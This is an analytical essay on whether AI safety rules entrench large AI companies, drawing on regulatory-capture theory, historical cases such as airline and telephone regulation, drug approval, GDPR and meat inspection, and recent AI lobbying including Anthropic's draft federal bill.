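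Stigler saw some limits to this protection. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. Regulation also causes expensive procedural delays and gives outsiders a say in the industry's affairs. An exemption for AI startups would be a fairly good example of the first limit.

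Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists explains how a rule that favors industry can win public support. The companies that stand to profit can leave the moral case to sincere advocates. Yandle developed the idea after reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. He had expected companies to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but some feared he would succeed.

The bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. As Yandle observes, they would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because they want less competition without any drop in demand. The equivalent in AI would be a company that favors licenses for new developers but opposes limits on what its own models may do.

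The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. It accepts that many of them are sincere, but argues that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied openly. Lawmakers know little about the technology and must rely on the companies' experts, who can shape the rules in their employers' favor. The argument is plausible but mostly about motive. R Street infers that motive from fierce competition, which threatens the incumbents' profits, while other critics infer it from the lack of competition. If both conditions count as evidence of capture, neither is strong evidence. R Street also names no AI rule that an incumbent obtained in this way.

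Stigler's "as a rule" has attracted similar criticism. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, his theory cannot explain how regulation begins, because industries have fought too many new regulations. Another ProMarket essay objects that Stigler treated each industry as a single bloc and based a general claim on two brief case studies. It adds that the theory does not easily explain the consumer and environmental laws of the 1970s, or the repeal soon afterward of rules that had protected airlines and trucking companies. AI companies are not a single bloc either, since IBM opposed the licensing regime that OpenAI requested.

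Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to the way Stigler inferred a law's purpose from its effects. Every regulation shifts money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss require three kinds of evidence for a claim of capture: a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and toward the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift. They admit that this high standard may miss some real cases.

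They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful but still worth having. For AI, this may be the more important point. A rule that gave OpenAI a modest advantage but also prevented a catastrophe would do far more good than harm, and the right response to its flaws would be to amend it.

### When the burden falls on the leaders

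Most of these mechanisms weaken or reverse if the law is designed differently. In the subscription example, suppose a coverage threshold exempts the small rivals while the incumbent still pays $100 million. The rivals' costs do not change, so the price stays at $100 and the incumbent is $100 million poorer.

Duties that rise with a model's capability have a similar effect. Suppose a developer must run $1 million of tests on an ordinary model and $100 million of tests on one that could help to design a pathogen. The leader reaches the expensive tier first, and its competitors can keep releasing cheaper models while it waits for results. If the leader has to publish its methods, competitors can also learn from its work. A license required only for models more capable than any now on sale would have the same effect.

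The relief may be temporary. A follower that reaches the upper tier two years later owes the same $100 million and has less revenue to pay it from. A legislature could help followers compete by raising the threshold as the frontier advances, so that they always stay below it, but this would conflict with safety because the law would stop covering capabilities that it had treated as dangerous a year or two before.

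Public testing avoids that conflict. If a government laboratory runs the tests at public expense, most of F disappears for every covered company, and the smallest gains the most relative to its size. But public testing doesn't reduce delay, and a long queue at an underfunded laboratory could hurt a startup more than paying a private auditor would.

### The cliff at the threshold

A revenue threshold can discourage companies just below it from growing. Suppose a law applies at $500 million in revenue and costs $10 million a year to comply with, and a company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs. Just below the threshold, the company earns $100 million. Just above it, the company earns $90 million, and it needs $550 million in revenue to earn $100 million again. A company that expects its revenue to end up between $500 million and $550 million would earn more by staying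 just below the threshold.

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. It estimated that the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labor. The threshold kept some firms small, but large firms did not benefit and in fact lost a little. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained the most because they escaped the duties and could hire at lower wages.

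The effect on innovation is more worrying. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that French firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, and that they increased their innovation less when demand for their exports grew. They estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.7%. But the loss was confined to incremental patents. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to pursue an innovation big enough to help it grow well beyond it.

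This suggests that a cliff would do little to stop a serious challenger at the AI frontier. A company whose revenue quadruples every year would grow from $500 million to $550 million in less than a month. The cliff matters more to a company with steady growth and a specialized product, which might settle for a smaller model or turn down customers to stay exempt. Legislators can soften the cliff by phasing in the duties above the threshold or by giving newly covered companies time to comply.

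### Signs of an entrenching rule

Some signs that a rule protects large companies are visible in the text of the law, and others appear only after it takes effect. Yandle suggested several, including specification standards, exemptions for existing producers and special reviews for new ones. Each can have an innocent explanation. An exemption, for example, may avoid the cost of withdrawing a product that millions of people already use. A strong case therefore needs several signs together. Because these signs concern a rule's effects, proving capture would also require evidence of intent.

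- Compliance takes a far larger share of the budget of the smallest company covered than of the largest. Under a neutral rule, small developers are exempt or the duties grow with size or risk.
- The rule exempts models already on the market, or makes new developers pass a review that existing ones never faced.
- It prescribes a method that the incumbents already use, especially one that depends on their patents or data, and accepts no other proof of safety.
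- A license has no deadline or published criteria, and incumbents can keep selling while newcomers wait.
- Developers must buy tests or certificates from a body that incumbents control. A public laboratory, or a choice of independent auditors, points the other way.
- The incumbents change nothing when the law takes effect, while smaller companies have to hire staff or drop products.
- Large companies lobby for the provisions that burden their rivals and against those that would cost them money. If they fight the whole bill, they probably do not expect it to protect them.
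- After the law passes, fewer companies enter, prices rise relative to similar markets that the law does not cover, or companies cluster just below the threshold.

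## Did safety and licensing rules entrench large firms in other industries?

Rules protected large companies from competition for decades in at least two American industries, airlines and telephones. The evidence on medicines, personal data and meat is less clear, partly because researchers rarely had a comparable unregulated market to study.

### Airlines

From 1938 to 1978, a company that wanted to run a scheduled airline between US states needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board. The 16 national airlines already flying, called trunk carriers, kept their routes automatically. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) explains that the board made its requirements for newcomers so strict that no new trunk carrier entered after 1938. Mergers had reduced the original 16 to 11 by the late 1970s, even though traffic had grown by at least 14% a year.

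The board also rationed routes. A trunk carrier that wanted to fly a route already served by another airline had to show that it would not harm that airline. In 1958 a single airline had at least 90% of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together had at least 90% on another 57. The board admitted some smaller airlines in the 1940s, but it kept them mostly on feeder routes, and in 1978 they still accounted for less than 10% of domestic passenger miles.

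The official aim was to prevent "destructive competition" and build a strong industry that would be useful in wartime. The airlines liked the idea too. During the Depression, both executives and officials preferred government coordination to an open market.

The board did not control flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with regulated fares. William Jordan of UCLA compared California routes with those in the Northeast Corridor. He concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32% to 47% lower without the board, according to Reason (1973). The comparison covered few routes, and differences between the two regions might explain some of the gap. Theodore Keeler of Berkeley therefore built a cost model of air fares, tested it on the unregulated California routes, and used it to predict what fares would have been without regulation in 30 major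 markets across the country.

In 1975 the Civil Aeronautics Board tried letting small charter airlines compete with the regulated ones and letting American Airlines cut fares by up to 45%. The Library of Congress (2022) describes these trials as successful, and three years later Congress ended control over which airlines could enter the market.

A separate agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, set the safety rules, and Congress left them in place when it deregulated airlines in 1978. Borenstein and Rose see little evidence that economic regulation and safety regulation affected each other much. New airlines such as People Express entered the market after 1978 even though they still had to meet the safety standards. For the previous forty years, the Civil Aeronautics Board had kept newcomers out by using its power to decide that the market did not need them.

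Critics of AI safety rules often miss this distinction. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson cites the board's record and warns that Anthropic would pass a federal approval process based on model size while startups would not. The comparison would fit an AI agency that could reject a developer because the market already had enough. It offers little support for his complaint about mandatory audits, which are closer to aircraft certification.

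Kleit (1991) reports that after entry controls ended, airline concentration rose again nationally, though not on individual routes, largely because the Department of Transportation allowed a series of mergers in the mid-1980s. An antimonopoly lawyer could fairly say that deregulation had worked and merger policy had then failed.

### Telephones

AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, kept rivals out in the name of safety. Its tariff, the published terms of service, banned customers from attaching any device "not furnished by the telephone company." Between 1959 and 1966, Thomas Carter sold about 3,500 of one such device, his Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio. The telephone companies warned customers that they could face penalties for using it.

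Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court sent the tariff question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part. It also said that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. A hearing examiner found that the Carterfone did no material harm to the network.

In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, written by Commissioner Nicholas Johnson (1968), the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on connecting outside devices to its telephone network because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. The ban also discriminated, since AT&T allowed its own connecting devices. AT&T could still exclude equipment that caused damage and set reasonable technical standards, which the commission thought would protect the network well enough.

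AT&T soon found another way to keep control. In November 1968 it filed new terms that let customers attach other companies' equipment only through a protective device that AT&T supplied. History of Computer Communications quotes Bernard Strassburg, then a senior FCC official, as saying that the company "went well beyond the requirements of Carterfone." Competitors complained to the FCC that the new terms also banned customers' own signaling units, even harmless ones. The terms took effect anyway, and about 160,000 of the devices were in use by July 1978.

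The lasting solution was a registration program. Once a manufacturer showed that its product met a technical standard, customers could plug it directly into the network. This protected the network, as AT&T's ban was supposed to, but AT&T no longer decided who could sell equipment.

The evidence is a legal record, so it doesn't show how much the ban raised prices or how many inventors gave up. But it is unusually good evidence on the safety claim, because AT&T had to defend that claim at a hearing and failed. The record also reflects poorly on the FCC, which let the ban AT&T had written take effect in 1957 and for years cited it in answer to inquiries without questioning whether it was lawful.

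### Drugs

Drug approval is a closer parallel to AI licensing, because the regulator has to judge a product that could kill people. Before 1962, US companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. The 1962 amendments removed the deadline, required proof that the drug worked, and gave the FDA power over clinical trials.

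The number of new drugs then fell sharply. Companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula not sold before, in each year from 1951 to 1962. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16.1. To estimate how much of the drop was due to the law, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, started from a simple model of drug development:

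n = k(N* − N)

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, N* is the number of formulas that companies want on the market, and N is the number they have already developed. Each year, companies close a fraction k of the gap between N* and N. Peltzman estimated N* from drug prescriptions and spending on doctors, fitted the model to 1948 through 1962, and found that k was about two thirds. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Companies introduced about 25 fewer, and Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole difference.

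That conclusion relies heavily on the model's prediction that drug introductions would have recovered without the amendments. New drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, which Peltzman attributes to market conditions. If the number had stayed at 27, the amendments would account for a loss of about 11 drugs a year. A comparison with Britain supports Peltzman's higher figure, though. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

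Peltzman estimated that having fewer drugs left patients worse off, by an amount equal to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases. This estimate weighs the value of the lost drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones. He reached the same conclusion when he used expert ratings of the drugs instead of market demand.

This evidence does not show which companies lost. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) gives Peltzman's wider estimates, which put the cost of reduced competition at $50 million a year in higher prices, and the cost of illness and death that the withheld drugs could have prevented at $300 million to $400 million. Even by a leading critic's estimates, weaker competition was a small part of the harm.

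Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) addresses entrenchment more directly by separating companies by size. It found that FDA regulation severely reduced research productivity at small firms. Large firms lost much less, and more than made up for it with extra sales because they faced fewer competitors. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern. More recent evidence comes from generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. After the United States made generics easier to approve in 2017, more companies entered the market and prices fell, according to *Peltzman Revisited*. Cheaper copies also weakened the incentive to invent new drugs, but the study estimates that consumers gained more than they lost.

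The health benefits of the amendments are harder to measure. Peltzman's 1973 article did not cover their effects on drug safety. Congress passed them after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, but the FDA had kept the drug off the US market under the old law. Regulation (2024), a magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes two drug researchers who believe that the 1962 rules would not have stopped thalidomide. That weakens the best-known argument for the amendments, but they may still have prevented harm that cannot be counted, because a company might drop a dangerous drug that it expects to fail the tests.

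A Cato Institute essay concedes that there is no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approves drugs too readily or rejects them too readily. An AI licensing agency would raise the same problem. If it prevented a catastrophe, the evidence would be hard to see, while the delays and missing startups would be fairly easy to count.

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies collect and share personal data. It applies to small and large companies and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue. Because it does not require companies to get a license, it offers a test of whether compliance costs and legal risk alone can favor large companies.

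Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Their software visited more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, posing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. Within a week of the GDPR deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4. Concentration in the vendor market, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose 17%, from 146 to 171.

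Google gained the most in relative terms. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell slightly. Overall concentration rose by a similar amount at sites with and without privacy pop-ups, which suggests that the websites, not their users, were choosing the vendors. A site worried about fines may feel safer with a well-known vendor, and a hospital choosing an AI supplier might reason the same way. This advantage is different from the ability to spread fixed costs.

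However, the large vendors also lost connections to websites. The two most widely used services together had roughly 8% fewer connections a week after the deadline than before it, while the rest had about 15% fewer. As a result, the two services' share of all connections between websites and vendors rose from 9.8% to 10.5%.

Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018. Overall concentration was back to its starting level, though concentration among advertising vendors was still 6.3% higher. Six months of data is too little to tell whether the GDPR entrenched large firms in the long run. Regulators issued few fines in 2018 and did not penalize any website over its cookies until December 2020, so sites may have gone back to their old vendors because the rules were barely enforced. The study also has no good control group, since websites outside Europe changed their behavior too, and it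 measures connections between websites and vendors, not prices or revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger effects among mobile apps. It tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Around the time the GDPR took effect, about a third of apps disappeared and the entry of new ones fell by 47.2%. The apps that left had accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so their exit probably affected few users. The fall in entry was more serious, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

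Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) raised a strong objection to the claim about exits, arguing that Google had removed many of those apps itself. The company had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and the number in its store began to drop almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar collapse.

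The finding on entry is better supported, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a clear-out at Google does not explain. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. But entry had started falling before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the app market may have been slowing down anyway. Comparing countries does not help much, because 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared in the year after the law took effect, against 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected developers everywhere or something else caused the losses.

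Fewer new apps would mean less choice for users, but showing that large developers had become harder to challenge would also require data on their market shares over several years.

### Meat inspection

In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the large meatpackers had already wanted better inspection for twenty years when Congress imposed federal inspection in 1906, because European countries had banned American meat over disease in the 1880s. The usual account is that Congress imposed inspection on these powerful companies after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed the filth of their Chicago slaughterhouses. Kolko attributed the pressure for reform to the export trade and "not, as has usually been supposed, the moralistic urgings of reformers," in a passage quoted in the essay *Gabriel Kolko's "The Triumph of Conservatism"*.

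Some contemporary testimony supports Kolko. Econlib (2010) quotes Thomas Wilson, who represented the large Chicago packers, as saying they had "always been in favor of the extension of the inspection." Sinclair similarly wrote that inspection began at the packers' request and that the public paid for it while the packers benefited.

Patrick Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024) agrees that the large packers gained from the 1906 law but disputes that they sought it. In his account, other groups proposed hostile laws in the 1880s and again in 1906, and the packers lobbied to make them less threatening. The Legal History Blog (2018), describing Newman's research, lists rival packers, cattlemen, railroads and local butchers among the groups involved. The final version of the law gave the large packers what Newman calls monopolistic privileges.

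Newman's account seems more plausible because it explains how the packers could oppose a bill and still profit from the result. Wilson's statement fits either account, since a company that expects a law to pass has good reason to say it favors the principle. If Newman is right, the public demand for inspection was genuine and the industry influenced the details.

Letters and speeches can show what the packers wanted, but not how many small competitors closed because of the law. Public funding of inspection also complicates the case for entrenchment. Small packers did not have to pay for the inspectors, although they may have had to spend a lot on their buildings to pass.

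### Comparing the cases

| Case | Permission needed to compete? | Did incumbents shape the rule? | Costs for small firms | Evidence of lasting protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Yes, for each airline and route | They sought it | Exclusion mattered more than cost | Strong |
| Telephones | Yes, from AT&T itself | AT&T wrote it | Exclusion, then AT&T's connecting device | Strong |
| Drugs | Yes, for each drug | Not the main charge | High, with no deadline for a decision | Moderate |
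| Data protection | No | Not the main charge | Compliance costs and legal risk | Weak |
| Meat | Yes, to sell across state lines | Disputed | Plant improvements; taxpayers funded inspection | Disputed |

Existing firms were most protected where a newcomer needed permission from someone with a reason to refuse it. The Civil Aeronautics Board saw protecting existing airlines as part of its job, and AT&T was judging its own competitors. The FDA had no duty to protect drug companies, yet its approval process still seems to have hurt small firms more than large ones. An independent regulator therefore doesn't fully protect newcomers if the tests are expensive and the wait has no limit. The GDPR imposed costs without requiring firms to get permission, and its clearest effect on concentration mostly faded within months, though weak enforcement may partly explain this.

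Five cases cannot show how often safety rules entrench large companies, and they are far from a random sample. Economists and historians studied most of them because somebody already suspected that the rules protected incumbents. If 5 safety rules out of 100 had that effect, a search for examples would find those 5 and miss the other 95. Few famous articles are about rules that left an industry much as it was. Much of the literature on drugs and airlines also comes from free-market economists and magazines, which were looking for the costs of regulation.

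These case studies are also biased in the other direction, because companies that never opened leave few records. A fairer test would choose a set of safety rules before anyone knew their effects, then track entry and market shares for several years in places with and without each rule. Trebbi and Zhang's figures are less selective because they cover American firms in general, but they measure compliance spending, not whether the largest firms became harder to challenge.

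## How much do large AI companies shape the safety rules?

Large AI companies have more access to legislators and officials than other groups in this debate, and one of them has written its own draft of a federal safety law. But access alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which also requires that the industry's actions moved policy away from the public interest. Researchers have found much less evidence of that.

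### The channels of influence

Lobbying is the easiest channel of influence to measure. Wei, Ezell and colleagues report in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States grew by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. Industry also took part in 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year. These figures do not separate companies that wanted safety rules from those that opposed them.

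Campaign money can have an effect before it is spent. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

People also move between government and the companies. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, joined the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral.

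Governments have too few technical staff, and companies help pay for some of them. A former congressional staffer said in the same interviews that extra technical expertise makes an office somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because companies influence the staff, or simply because the staff understand the subject better.

Federal agencies have to consider the evidence people submit in comments on proposed rules, so companies could use comments to exploit what they know. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support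 for the idea that companies capture policy through comments alone. However, they left out reports attached to the comments, where a company might put its best data, and they did not check what the agencies then decided. They also cite earlier research in which businesses had an outsized influence on final rules, so large companies may be able to shape rules without supplying much evidence in their comments.

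Companies can shape the work of standards bodies or slow it down. One of the 17 interviews raised the possibility that some companies were deliberately delaying AI standards. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which industry helped to draft, grew weaker at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies' own safety tests and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) are also a way to influence the law. A company that already has a testing method can offer it to regulators as a reason not to regulate.

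Research funding shapes the rules more slowly. Academics who study large models often need computing power that only companies can provide, which steers them toward questions the companies find useful. A company can also fund researchers who already agree with it, so it doesn't have to change anyone's opinion.

### What the studies of capture found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in fifteen interviews. Direct advocacy came up in thirteen, influence over academia in ten, and the withholding or selective release of information in nine. Influence through the media came up in seven, as did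 status, such as politicians' wish to be close to "the cool tech CEO."

Most of these experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One thought developers had not yet sold enough to be worth protecting, a reason that no longer holds for OpenAI or Anthropic. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a good point. Most of those interviewed did not think companies had already captured US policy. The sample was small and hand-picked, though, and counting the channels experts worried about does not measure how far any channel changed a rule.

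The philosopher Thomas Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. He describes the injustices that captured rules could cause and criticizes several proposals for preventing them. As Dickinson summarizes them, his reasons are that the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few of those companies hold most of the resources. These are good reasons for caution, but they do not show that capture has occurred.

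Groups outside the AI industry also have reason to influence the safety rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, universities, health care providers and media companies. They would be tempted to use a powerful AI regulator to hold AI developers back.

Birhane and colleagues published the largest count in June 2026. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and searched for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people labeled each article separately and then discussed their disagreements. They found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11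 of the Reuters reports.

The number is less precise than it sounds. Before discussing their choices, the two labelers had picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The number also depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles, which researchers had collected because they were about capture, but in only 3% of the Reuters reports.

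The definition of capture is also broad enough to include hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment, and ignoring privacy or copyright law. A company that breaks copyright law may deserve a large fine, but it has not changed the law. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms affected any regulation, although they still call on policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency.

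They identified 11 recurring arguments that accompanied these tactics, led by the claim that regulation stifles innovation and complaints about red tape. None was a call for stricter rules. If large companies were mainly trying to burden their rivals with safety requirements, one would expect at least some of these articles to show them asking for more.

### The bill that Anthropic drafted

In the clearest case of a company writing its own rules, Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Politico the bill put into practice a policy framework Anthropic had promoted since June.

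The draft required outside evaluators to periodically assess frontier developers and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would let only the Commerce Department try to stop a model, and the department would have to persuade a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. The narrow trigger that Merchant attacked resembles thresholds already in California law.

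Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves without a license or minimum standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

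The blocking power drew the most anger. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. The bill would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a frontier model harder to stop than under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, another AI policy group, objected that the bill would override state safety laws without letting federal rules change as the technology does. Hashim did think some provisions were better than those of the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on models that escape containment.

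Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas in the form of a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because they were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this statement and rejects it, arguing that a first draft becomes the starting point for negotiation, so a company that begins with a poor compromise should expect to end up with something worse.

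Amodei responded on December 7. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the draft. He said that some congressional offices had asked for text, that his staff had gone too far by producing a complete document, and that the language on state laws was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally join the lobbying in the coming months.

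The explanation may well be true, but it hardly answers the charge of capture. Congressional offices needed help with a difficult subject, so they asked one of the companies they were planning to regulate and received a bill that would limit the government's power over that company. The company did influence the bill, but nothing has come of it so far because Congress has not passed it. The people who forced Anthropic to promise changes were mostly safety advocates, whom critics sometimes treat as the companies' allies.

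### Can evaluators inside a company be independent?

A month before the leak, Amodei had proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access without waiting for a law.

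In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that this can work without state backing. He points out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and threatens large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one of those jobs. An evaluator on a matching salary would depend on the people who fund the industry.

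Karpf expects the result to look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

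The last objection is the hardest to answer because it applies even if everyone is honest. Amodei could fairly reply that voluntary access is better than none, since outsiders can't otherwise see how a company trains a model. But the company can withdraw that access when it matters most.

The Enron example shows that a legal requirement is not enough either. US law required Enron to have an outside audit, but Enron chose and paid the auditor. Anthropic's October draft had the same weakness. It would have made evaluation compulsory, as Karpf wanted, but let developers pay evaluators who needed no license. Having a public body choose the evaluator would address this more directly than regulating how the developer pays.

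The AI Now Institute sees a similar problem in the AI safety institutes the British and American governments set up in 2023. It describes most work on AI safety as voluntary and led by industry, and says that companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, set or helped develop many of the institutes' standards. On this account, public concern about extinction ended up bringing governments closer to the companies.

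The point about voluntary cooperation is convincing, since an institute that needs a company's permission to test a model has a reason to avoid offending it. The claim about who set the standards has less support. The evidence cited for Anthropic's role is an agreement under which the US institute would work with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing. This shows that the government needed the companies' cooperation, but not that the companies decided what counted as safe. Wei and colleagues consider some industry involvement unavoidable and even desirable, because regulators need to see inside the systems. A legal right to test models could have given the institutes more independence than keeping the companies at a distance.

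### Which bills have the companies supported?

Safety advocates' main reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that the largest companies have usually fought safety bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while xAI supported it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* points out the irony that many opponents had called the bill a plot by the big AI companies to capture regulation.

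Anthropic helped weaken the bill and later gave it cautious support. It first objected to the bill, then asked for changes, and finally told Governor Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain of this. The amended bill no longer created a new state agency or let the attorney general sue a developer for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred.

Lobbying in Europe followed the same pattern. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and raise the compute threshold for its strictest duties. A higher threshold would apply those duties to fewer models, so companies would be unlikely to seek one if the duties were meant to keep competitors out.

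DiFeliciantonio (2025) reports in *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* that California's SB 53 of 2025 came out of long negotiations among legislators, industry leaders and academics. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted comparable federal or European commitments. The bill mostly required transparency and whistleblower protections, so it was less of a burden on the companies than SB 1047 would have been.

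The companies split again in 2026 over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate, with Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

AI companies, executives and investors also fund opposing sides in politics. Birhane and colleagues report that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars to political committees that promote "industry-friendly policies." Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

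Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, the industry is less friendly to safety rules than its public positions suggest, which strengthens the safety advocates' reply.

### Weak rules, or rules that only they can meet?

Critics accuse large AI companies of wanting weak regulation, and also of wanting regulation so strict that only they can afford to comply. A company could want each at different times, but a single bill can rarely be both.

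Most of the evidence suggests that large AI companies want weak regulation. That aim explains the opposition to SB 1047, the lobbying in Europe, and the committees that Brockman and Zuckerberg support, and it explains Anthropic's October draft fairly well. If evaluators competed to offer the cheapest audit, as Bullock predicted, a small developer could afford one too. The bill might have done little for safety, but it would have been a poor way to keep out competitors.

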